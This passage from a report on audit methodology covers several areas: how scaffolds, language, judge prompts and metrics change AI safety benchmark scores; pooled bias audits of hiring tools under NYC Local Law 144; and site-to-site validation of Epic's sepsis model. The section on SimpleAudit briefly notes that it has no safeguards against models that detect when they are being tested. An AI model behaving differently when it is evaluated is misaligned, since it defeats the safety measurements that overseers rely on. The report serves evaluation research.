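| Direct | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to treat scores less than two points apart as practically equivalent. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both met that standard, so the average score stayed practically the same under two of the three changes.

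Much of the map-reduce effect seems to come from the scaffold damaging the test questions. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question into parts. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness and retested five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4 Maverick. The repair also changed the models' instructions, so we can't attribute all of the remaining loss to a change in behaviour.

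In a separate experiment, scores changed with the form of the question. Five models answered 220 questions both with answer options and in their own words. Without options, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% and the share of unbiased answers from 94.3% to 99.2%, while scores on a general knowledge test fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 with options and Opus 4.6 without them. But a program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, while another AI model judged the free answers, so some of the difference may come from the scoring.

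The averages also hide large differences between models. Under map-reduce, the average sycophancy score rose only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6's score fell 16.8 points and Llama 4 Maverick's rose 18.8. A company that used the average to predict its own model's behavior in this scaffold could be badly wrong, even about the direction of the change.

The multi-agent scaffold looked harmless on average, but it changed behaviour on the bias test. Some of the test's questions come with a passage that contains the answer. Others come with a passage that leaves the answer open, and the correct response is "unknown". With a critic, accuracy on the open questions rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. To find out why, Gringras kept the number of steps constant and changed only the critic's instructions, with 300 questions per condition. The most aggressive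 instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) to 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). Minimal instructions changed it by less than four points. Strong instructions to look for bias apparently make models less likely to give an answer that the passage contains.

These were simple scaffolds without web search or other outside tools, so commercial products may behave differently. Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, helped build the experiment's software. Without its results, the map-reduce effect shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. That estimate is far too uncertain to support a decision about whether to release a model.

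### Norwegian and English scenarios

In Solanke's catalogue, 165 of the 195 benchmarks are only in English, so an auditor who works in another language often has to reuse an English result or build a new test. Gautam and colleagues built a test for Norwegian. In their tool, SimpleAudit, one AI model plays the user for five turns, the tested model replies, and a third model judges how serious any failure was. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. They tested seven models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 3, on four sets of Norwegian scenarios and three sets of English ones, and ran everything ten times.

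| Model (billions of parameters) | Norwegian average | English average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B | 23 | 68 |
| Qwen 9B | 42 | 79 |
| Qwen 27B | 60 | 84 |
| Qwen 35B | 57 | 78 |
| Gemma 4B | 17 | 8 |
| Gemma 12B | 38 | 24 |
| Gemma 27B | 44 | 22 |

Every Qwen model scored higher in English, by 21 to 45 points, and every Gemma model scored higher in Norwegian, by 10 to 22 points. With a pass mark of 60, Qwen 9B would pass in English but fail in Norwegian. The language can also change which of two models scores higher. Gemma 12B is 15 points ahead of Qwen 4B in Norwegian but 44 points behind it in English. In measurement invariance terms, a difference in intercepts alone can't produce such a reversal.

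The English scenarios are not translations of the Norwegian ones, so language cannot be assumed to explain the whole difference in scores. The Norwegian sets include public services and questions about the Norwegian language, while one of the English sets tests whether a model obeys its operator's instructions. On healthcare, which both languages cover, Qwen 27B scored 70 in Norwegian and 69 in English, so its 24-point average gap comes entirely from other subjects. Qwen 4B had a large gap on healthcare, scoring 28 in Norwegian and 58 in English. The judge was also a Qwen model, and AI judges can favour answers like their own. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need to translate the same scenarios and have bilingual people check the judge's ratings.

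The choice of metric also matters within Norwegian. Gautam and colleagues compared Gemma with Borealis, another family of models, for possible use by a public agency. At 27 billion parameters, Borealis's average on the language scenarios was 1.6 points better than Gemma's, but its rate of critical failures on them was 3.8 points higher. An agency that cares most about avoiding critical failures could reasonably choose Gemma despite Borealis's better average.

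### Judging the same answers again

When a model gives new answers under new conditions, researchers have trouble separating a change in its behaviour from a change in the measurement. If they instead save the answers and judge the same ones again, any difference must come from the judging.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) compared safety ratings of AI advice on health and money with and without information about the user. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to six general questions on each of eight themes. Healthcare and finance professionals wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI judge then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a user with one of these profiles.

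For the most vulnerable users, the average rating fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with medium vulnerability, it fell by about a point for health advice and hardly changed for financial advice. For the least vulnerable, it stayed the same or rose slightly. If the pass mark were 4, advice that passed for a generic user would fail for the most vulnerable users.

An answer might recommend strict budgeting to someone who already skips meals to pay off debts. A judge who knows about the skipped meals is answering a more specific question than a judge who doesn't. Both ratings could be right, so their disagreement is a different problem from noise.

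In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to the question, so that the models could adapt their advice. The rating for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, but was still about a point below the rating from a judge that didn't see the user's profile. Ratings did not differ significantly between the facts that users said they would mention and those that professionals thought most relevant, partly because the two lists were nearly the same. The main result had the same direction across all three models and both subjects, but its size is less certain because nobody compared the AI judge's ratings with those of human experts.

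The judge's instructions can change the score even when the judge has the same information. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer under twelve versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Some versions asked for a verdict on each claim, and others for one overall verdict. Some also told the judge to act as an expert.

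DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version of the judge's prompt. Under a 20% limit, the model would pass with three versions and fail with nine. GPT-4.1's rate ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%, so it would pass with all of them. The planned differences between versions moved the average rate by only two or three points, but small changes in phrasing moved DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 points between versions with the same design. The strictest versions had small wording changes, such as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", and Zhang could not say why these had such an effect.

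Most of the instability came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test. The rate of harmful answers to these requests varied by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological weapons and zero for harassment, where the judge found no harmful answers. People also disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a song is harmful, so it isn't surprising that the judge's verdict depended on the phrasing. An auditor could reasonably trust the weapons score more than the combined score.

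The ranking changed less across versions than the rates did. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every version, and MiniMax M2 was the safest or tied for safest. The models in the middle often changed places. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so the experiment can't show which version was right. It also used one judge and one answer per request, so it didn't measure variation in the models' behaviour.

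### Testing the test

Gautam and colleagues tried to show that SimpleAudit measured safety before they relied on its scores. They required the score to separate safe models from unsafe ones, to vary more with the tested model than with the simulated user or the judge, and to stay stable across repeated tests. They checked these requirements on a single set of eight Norwegian scenarios.

The first test compared ordinary models with copies altered to remove their tendency to refuse. With any reasonably capable judge and simulated user, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored higher than one of the altered copy at least 89% of the time. The tested model explained the most variation in scores, but the simulated user and the judge also had substantial effects. When GPT-5 played the user, even the safe models failed so often that the differences between them almost disappeared. A very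 hard test can therefore be as useless for comparing models as a saturated one.

On the third requirement, a single run of a safe model typically scored 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs, which is enough to reverse many comparisons. The average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. That figure understates the error, because the nine runs are among the ten they are compared with, but repeating the test clearly helps.

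Such checks can mislead. Gautam and colleagues applied the same three to Petri, Anthropic's tool for exploring model behaviour, which rates conversations on 38 scales. Its "concerning" scale passed all three. A scale for unprompted bizarre behaviour was stable, and the tested model explained far more of the variation in its scores than the simulated user or the judge did. But at two of the three model sizes, the scale could not separate safe models from altered ones. Its scores reflected differences in model size, so an auditor who checked only stability and the sources of variation would have accepted it as a measure of safety.

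Even the first check covers only part of what people mean by safety, because the altered copies differ from the originals mainly in how readily they refuse requests. A score could pass all three checks and still miss bad financial advice to someone in debt. SimpleAudit also has no safeguards against models that can detect when they are being tested.

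## Hiring tools: what pooled bias audits missed

New York City's Local Law 144 has required published bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. The audits use the same metric, the impact ratio, for every kind of job, from warehouse work to investment banking. One vendor has given outside researchers millions of its hiring recommendations, so we can compare the pooled ratio for all jobs with the ratio for each job.

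### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit in the past year and they have published a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates about the tool. The final rule from DCWP, the city agency that enforces the law, covers only tools whose output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules people's conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets these criteria. If an employer publishes no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it has broken the law or has no tool that the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

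For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. An employer who interviews only the top tenth may get a very different ratio. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with the same spread and averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55% of one group and 45% of the other score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.82. But 12.2% and 7.8% reach the top tenth of all scores, for a ratio of 0.64.

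Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. Auditors and journalists often compare the results with the four-fifths rule, but DCWP's guidance states that the law requires no specific action based on the results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching the law, although anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

The rule also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The rule sets no minimum contribution, so an employer's own applicants may make up a tiny part of the audit it publishes. The pooled data also doesn't have to come from the same type of position, according to Workforce Bulletin's *New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Publishes FAQs*.

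### How pooling can hide a gap

Suppose an auditor examines a tool that two employers use, one for warehouse jobs and one for finance jobs.

| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The selection-rate ratios for both jobs fall well below the four-fifths pass mark, with White applicants at a disadvantage in the warehouse and Black applicants at a disadvantage in finance. Yet the pooled ratio is 1.00, which indicates parity. A Black applicant whom the tool rejects for a finance job does not benefit from its higher selection rate for Black applicants in the warehouse.

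A group's pooled selection rate is an average of its rates in the separate jobs, weighted by where its members apply:

pooled rate = Σ (share of the group's applications that go to the job × the group's selection rate in that job).

Pooling can also create a gap that exists in none of the jobs. Suppose one job selects 80% of applicants from each group and another selects 20% from each. If 80 of 100 White applicants apply for the first job, 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled selection rates are 68% and 32%. The ratio is 0.47, even though each job selects both groups at the same rate. This is Simpson's paradox, where a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when the data are separated.

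### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then recommends or rejects each applicant. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

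Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio to the White rate is 0.90 for Black applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants, both well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers also reported only combined figures and found no differences that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

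Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, because US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
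| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |

If applications from every group had been recommended for those positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have been recommended. Only six positions showed adverse impact on Hispanic applicants, and four on White applicants.

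The affected positions attracted more than their share of applications from Black people. Some of that difference is probably statistical, since the same gap is easier to detect in a position with thousands of applicants than in one with a few dozen.

To test for significance, Bommasani and colleagues calculated

*z* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>)),

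where *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the two groups' selection rates, *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate of both groups together. A *z* of at least 1.96 counts as significant at the 5% level. In the warehouse example, *z* is 0.2/0.071, or 2.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If only ten people from each group had applied and six and four had passed, the impact ratio would still be 0.67 but *z* would be just 0.9.

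Hundreds of such tests could produce a few dozen false alarms even if the models treated every group alike. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which relies on each test's *p*-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. The correction sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and applies stricter cut-offs to the smaller ones. With 100 tests, the cut-off is 0.0005 for the smallest *p*-value, 0.005 for the tenth smallest and 0.05 for the largest. The auditor finds the largest *p*-value that is below its own cut-off, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller *p*-value. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms.

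Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact rises from 82 to 136 for Black applicants (17.6%) and from 47 to 75 for Asian applicants (8.5%). Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much legally, because an agency can investigate one employer without testing hundreds of others. Even the corrected figures may include slightly too many false alarms. The formula treats the comparison group as chosen in advance, but the auditor picks the group with the highest rate, and the highest of several noisy rates tends to be partly luck.

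Positions differed so much partly because they used different models, even though pymetrics supplied them all. The 1,746 positions used 555 models, each trained on a particular group of employees. A pooled ratio for pymetrics therefore describes the vendor's models as a group more than any model that assessed an applicant. The company tries to remove adverse impact from each model before release, and outside researchers, in a study it funded, found that seven models were trained with this constraint. A model can pass that check and still show a gap when different people apply, as the theory of fairness transfer predicts. But Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether differences in who applied caused the gaps.

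Pooling results within an occupational group can also hide gaps. In computer and mathematical jobs, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 pass mark, yet 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. Of the occupational groups the researchers examined, only architecture and engineering had average ratios below the mark, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

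Dividing applicants by both race and sex revealed more adverse impact. Positions with adverse impact on Black women received 43.84% of Black women's applications. Part of this increase comes from the method, because each group's rate is compared with the highest rate among a larger number of groups.

### How far do these results reach?

About 60% of the applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it. The researchers didn't guess the missing data and tested only positions where at least 30 applicants reported their race. They expect their figures to underestimate total adverse impact, since they could not count people with no recorded race or positions with too little data. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low, because the applicants and positions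 left out may differ from those tested.

The applicants also came from many countries. About 16% listed the United States as their country, and 54% listed none. The most common city was London. The four-fifths rule and the racial categories come from American law, so the study applies a metric outside its original setting. An impact ratio still measures a gap in recommendations to applicants in London, but it has no particular legal meaning there.

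Because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs, Bommasani and colleagues can't say whether an equally useful model with smaller gaps was available, which would matter in a lawsuit. They also didn't see whom the employers hired. The data come from one vendor with an unusual method, so the 10.62% is not an estimate for hiring software in general. Data from one vendor are still enough to show whether a good pooled ratio can conceal bad ratios in individual jobs.

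### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection, and the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and position as one audit. A single audit can contain more than 20 impact ratios, so percentages of reports, audits and ratios are not comparable.

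| What the percentage counts | Finding |
|---|---|
| Reports | 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and the data type was unclear in 9% |
| Audits | 62% did not identify the job |
| Audits | 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants |
| Audits | 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8 |
| Sets of ratios (by sex, by race, or by both) | 23% contained at least one ratio below 0.8 |
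| Ratios for which the researchers could calculate bounds | 70% could be below 0.8, depending on the missing data |

Wright and colleagues had earlier examined 386 ratios in 13 reports and found that 96% exceeded 0.8. That result is compatible with the 53%. In DCWP's own format, an audit can contain 23 ratios, of which three equal 1 by definition. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4% chance of missing the pass mark, 56% of audits would contain at least one that did. The 53% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that about half of the tools discriminate. Many of the ratios also describe very small groups.

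Pooling made the audits hard to interpret because readers often couldn't tell how many of the applicants had applied to the employer that published the audit. Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results that appeared more than once without explanation, which they call silent duplicates. Some appeared in the reports of different employers that used tools from the same vendor. Pooling is a plausible explanation, but the reports didn't contain enough information to confirm it.

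Test data caused more basic problems. The rule allows an auditor to use test data when there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, DCWP has set no specific requirement for statistical significance and almost none for the test data. At least one audit generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group on average, so such an audit would probably produce good impact ratios whatever the real tool did. Another audit used test data that produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

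Auditors also calculated impact ratios in different ways. By law, the comparison group is the one with the highest selection rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had chosen the comparison group differently. For example, one auditor apparently considered only groups that made up more than 2% of the data.

Two of the tools, one that looked for plagiarism in coding tests and one that analysed images, selected people for an outcome that a candidate would not want. This reverses the meaning of the ratio, because the group with a ratio of 1 is the one that the tool flags most often. Gerchick and colleagues left both tools out of their analysis of ratios, but someone who compared every published ratio with 0.8 could easily have misread theirs.

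### How much difference can missing data make?

To see how much the missing data could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds for each group's selection rate. If *a* members of a group applied and *s* were selected, and *x* applicants have no recorded race, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

Both bounds assume that everyone with missing data belonged to this group. The lower bound assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper bound assumes that it selected them all. Dividing each bound by the selection rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio.

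The worked example in DCWP's rule shows how wide these bounds can be. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. Another 250 people have no recorded race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 170/640 to 420/640, depending on how many of them the tool selected, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

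The missing people are very unlikely to all belong to one group, so Gerchick and colleagues also tried assuming that they had the same racial mix as everyone else. This lowered the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 from 70% to 28%. In DCWP's example, about 38 of the 250 would then be Black, and the ratio of 0.84 could be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.94, so it might still fall below 0.8.

These bounds show only what is possible, so the 70% doesn't mean that 70% of the ratios were below 0.8. An auditor can narrow the bounds by reporting how often the tool selected the people with missing data. If it selected half of the 250, that rules out the case in which it rejected all of them.

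### When is pooling justified?

The best argument for pooling is that small samples produce unreliable ratios. In DCWP's second worked example, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Only four are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, and three of them score above the median. Their 75% rate ties for the highest, so the other groups' ratios are calculated against it. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the rate would be 100% and every other group's ratio would fall by a quarter. Hispanic men would drop from 1.00 to 0.75, below the four-fifths pass mark. The rule lets auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4%, so the exclusion doesn't apply.

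A significance test prevents some false alarms, but it also misses real gaps. Suppose 300 White and 30 Black people apply for a job, and 60% of the White applicants pass. The gap is statistically significant only if 12 or fewer of the Black applicants pass, a ratio of pass rates of 0.67 or less. The test would usually miss a tool with a true ratio of 0.75. If ten employers used the same model and cut-off for similar jobs, pooling their applicants could reveal the gap.

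That argument doesn't support pooling warehouse jobs with finance jobs, or pooling models that share only a vendor. Unlike the federal guidelines, New York's rule doesn't require the other employers' circumstances to be similar. This looser rule also makes it easier to choose a pool for its favorable ratio.

As a compromise between pooling all jobs and auditing each one separately, auditors can calculate the gap within each job and average the gaps, giving more weight to jobs with more applicants. This avoids Simpson's paradox, since it never compares applicants for one job with applicants for another. It can also detect a small gap that recurs in many jobs. But opposite gaps still cancel out, as they would in the warehouse and finance example, so auditors also need to check whether the gaps vary between jobs by more than chance would explain.

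Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact by position, and adapt the method to whether the data come from one position, one employer or many. Results for each position seem essential where samples are large enough, as they were for hundreds of positions at pymetrics. Where samples are small, an auditor could pool similar positions, explain why they are similar, and publish the number of applicants for each position.

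Some harms are visible only when researchers link records across employers. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% received no recommendation. If each decision had been independent and had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison that allowed for different rejection rates between positions, and the models still rejected the same people everywhere more often than independent decisions would. They found no such excess in data from an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. An audit of each position separately could find perfect impact ratios and miss the excess among pymetrics applicants.

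### The four-fifths rule as a stand-in for the law

Even when calculated separately for each job, the ratio doesn't establish whether a hiring tool is legally discriminatory. Gerchick and colleagues point out that the four-fifths rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and that the EEOC itself has called it "merely a rule of thumb". They cite Watkins and Chen's *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2024), first circulated in 2022, which criticizes AI researchers for treating this one part of discrimination law as a general measure of disparate impact.

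The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts passes or rejections. If a tool passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio is 0.92, above the pass mark. But the tool rejects 2% of men and 10% of women, so a woman is five times as likely to be rejected. The statistical significance of the gap is the same either way, but the four-fifths rule uses only the ratio of pass rates. The choice matters most for tools that pass nearly everyone, such as an early screen for basic requirements.

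A good ratio also doesn't show that a tool is useful. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the test under the Civil Rights Act is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. She warns that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that not even the employer can explain. The city's bias audits don't address that test because they contain no information about who was qualified, so a tool that picked applicants at random would do very well in them.

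These objections apply to using the 0.8 rule as a final judgment. It is still useful for finding jobs that deserve a closer look, and Bommasani and colleagues used it that way, together with a significance test.

### Enforcement in 2026

New York City has done little to enforce the law. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under it. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how complaints were handled and how accurate compliance reviews were, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where DCWP had found one. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consulting firm that conducts these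 bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Samuel Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who became commissioner in 2026. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees.

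Stricter enforcement would probably lead to more audits, but not necessarily better ones. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites complaints about employers who failed to have an audit done, publish a summary or give notice. It does not list low impact ratios or pools that combine unrelated jobs. An employer could therefore comply fully by publishing a pooled ratio of 0.90, even if the tool shows adverse impact in the job being filled. The pooling provisions are in DCWP's own rule, so the agency could presumably require results for each job without a new law.

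## Hospital tools: the same checks at different sites

Hospitals usually find out which patients were ill, whereas hiring audits rarely show which rejected applicants could have done the job. Researchers can therefore compare a medical tool's predictions with actual outcomes at different hospitals. Such comparisons have shown that Epic's sepsis model was less accurate at other hospitals than its developer had reported, and that a widely used risk score passed a fairness check on the wrong quantity.

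### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a cut-off. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

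In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it caught had not received timely antibiotics.

The change of hospital doesn't explain the whole difference. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and removed scores produced after doctors had acted.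 Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but used a different definition.

Epic replied that a higher cut-off would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more sepsis cases. It wouldn't change the AUROC, which covers every possible cut-off.

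A later study of nine hospitals in one network gives better evidence about the effect of the site. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for these hospitals. The two lowest figures came from the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of stays. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. Patel and colleagues combined three studies into an average AUROC of 0.65, but results varied so much between hospitals that this average is a poor guide to any one of them.

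### A better model without a common cut-off

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can fit to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems that had done so. For each system, they found the cut-off at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

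| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who trigger an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Patients with an alert who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to Epic.

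The cut-offs differed greatly even after local fitting. With Emory's cut-off of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, while Michigan's cut-off of 14 would have given Emory's staff many more false alarms. Which site did best also depends on the metric. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but an alert was more likely to be right in Oregon, where sepsis was more common.

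The last row of the table matters because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If we count those cases as missed, the model caught 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory, instead of 60% at both.

Some of the variation in AUROC probably comes from the mix of patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model had an AUROC of 0.89 over 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. A model can easily rank most of these people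 below someone who is seriously ill. A hospital with many minor cases can therefore report a high AUROC even if the model is mediocre at finding sepsis among admitted patients. The median visit lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, which had the highest AUROCs, and about a day or more at the other two.

### What counts as a case, and as a prediction

A model's AUROC can change with the definition of sepsis, even when the hospital, patients and model stay the same. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 under a definition for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the clinical definition used to train the model, and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality reporting. That range is almost as wide as the one across the four health systems. Staff did not see the scores during this study, so alerts could not have influenced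 who met each definition.

The method of counting predictions can make an even larger difference. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local fitting, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts system near Boston. They first gave each stay a single score, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. They then checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

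The second method is closer to a nurse's experience, since nurses have to respond to each alert without knowing how the stay will end. But its result depends on how far ahead the model has to predict. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they assessed individual predictions over 12 hours. Tufts averaged separate hourly results, which may explain part of the difference.

The way a hospital sets up the software around a model can also change the model's performance. Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeated alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the average AUROC fell to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. They suggest that an early false alarm can mute an alert that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis.

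Similar AUROCs can also hide a fairness problem. At Tufts, the AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.86 for those aged 34 to 69. But at the cut-off of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model caught 35% of cases in the younger group and 59% in the older one. Wong and colleagues' fairness audit compared AUROCs and found no major differences between groups beyond those associated with their sepsis rates. Comparing AUROCs can't rule out large differences in missed cases at the cut-off a hospital uses.

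### Right about cost and wrong about illness

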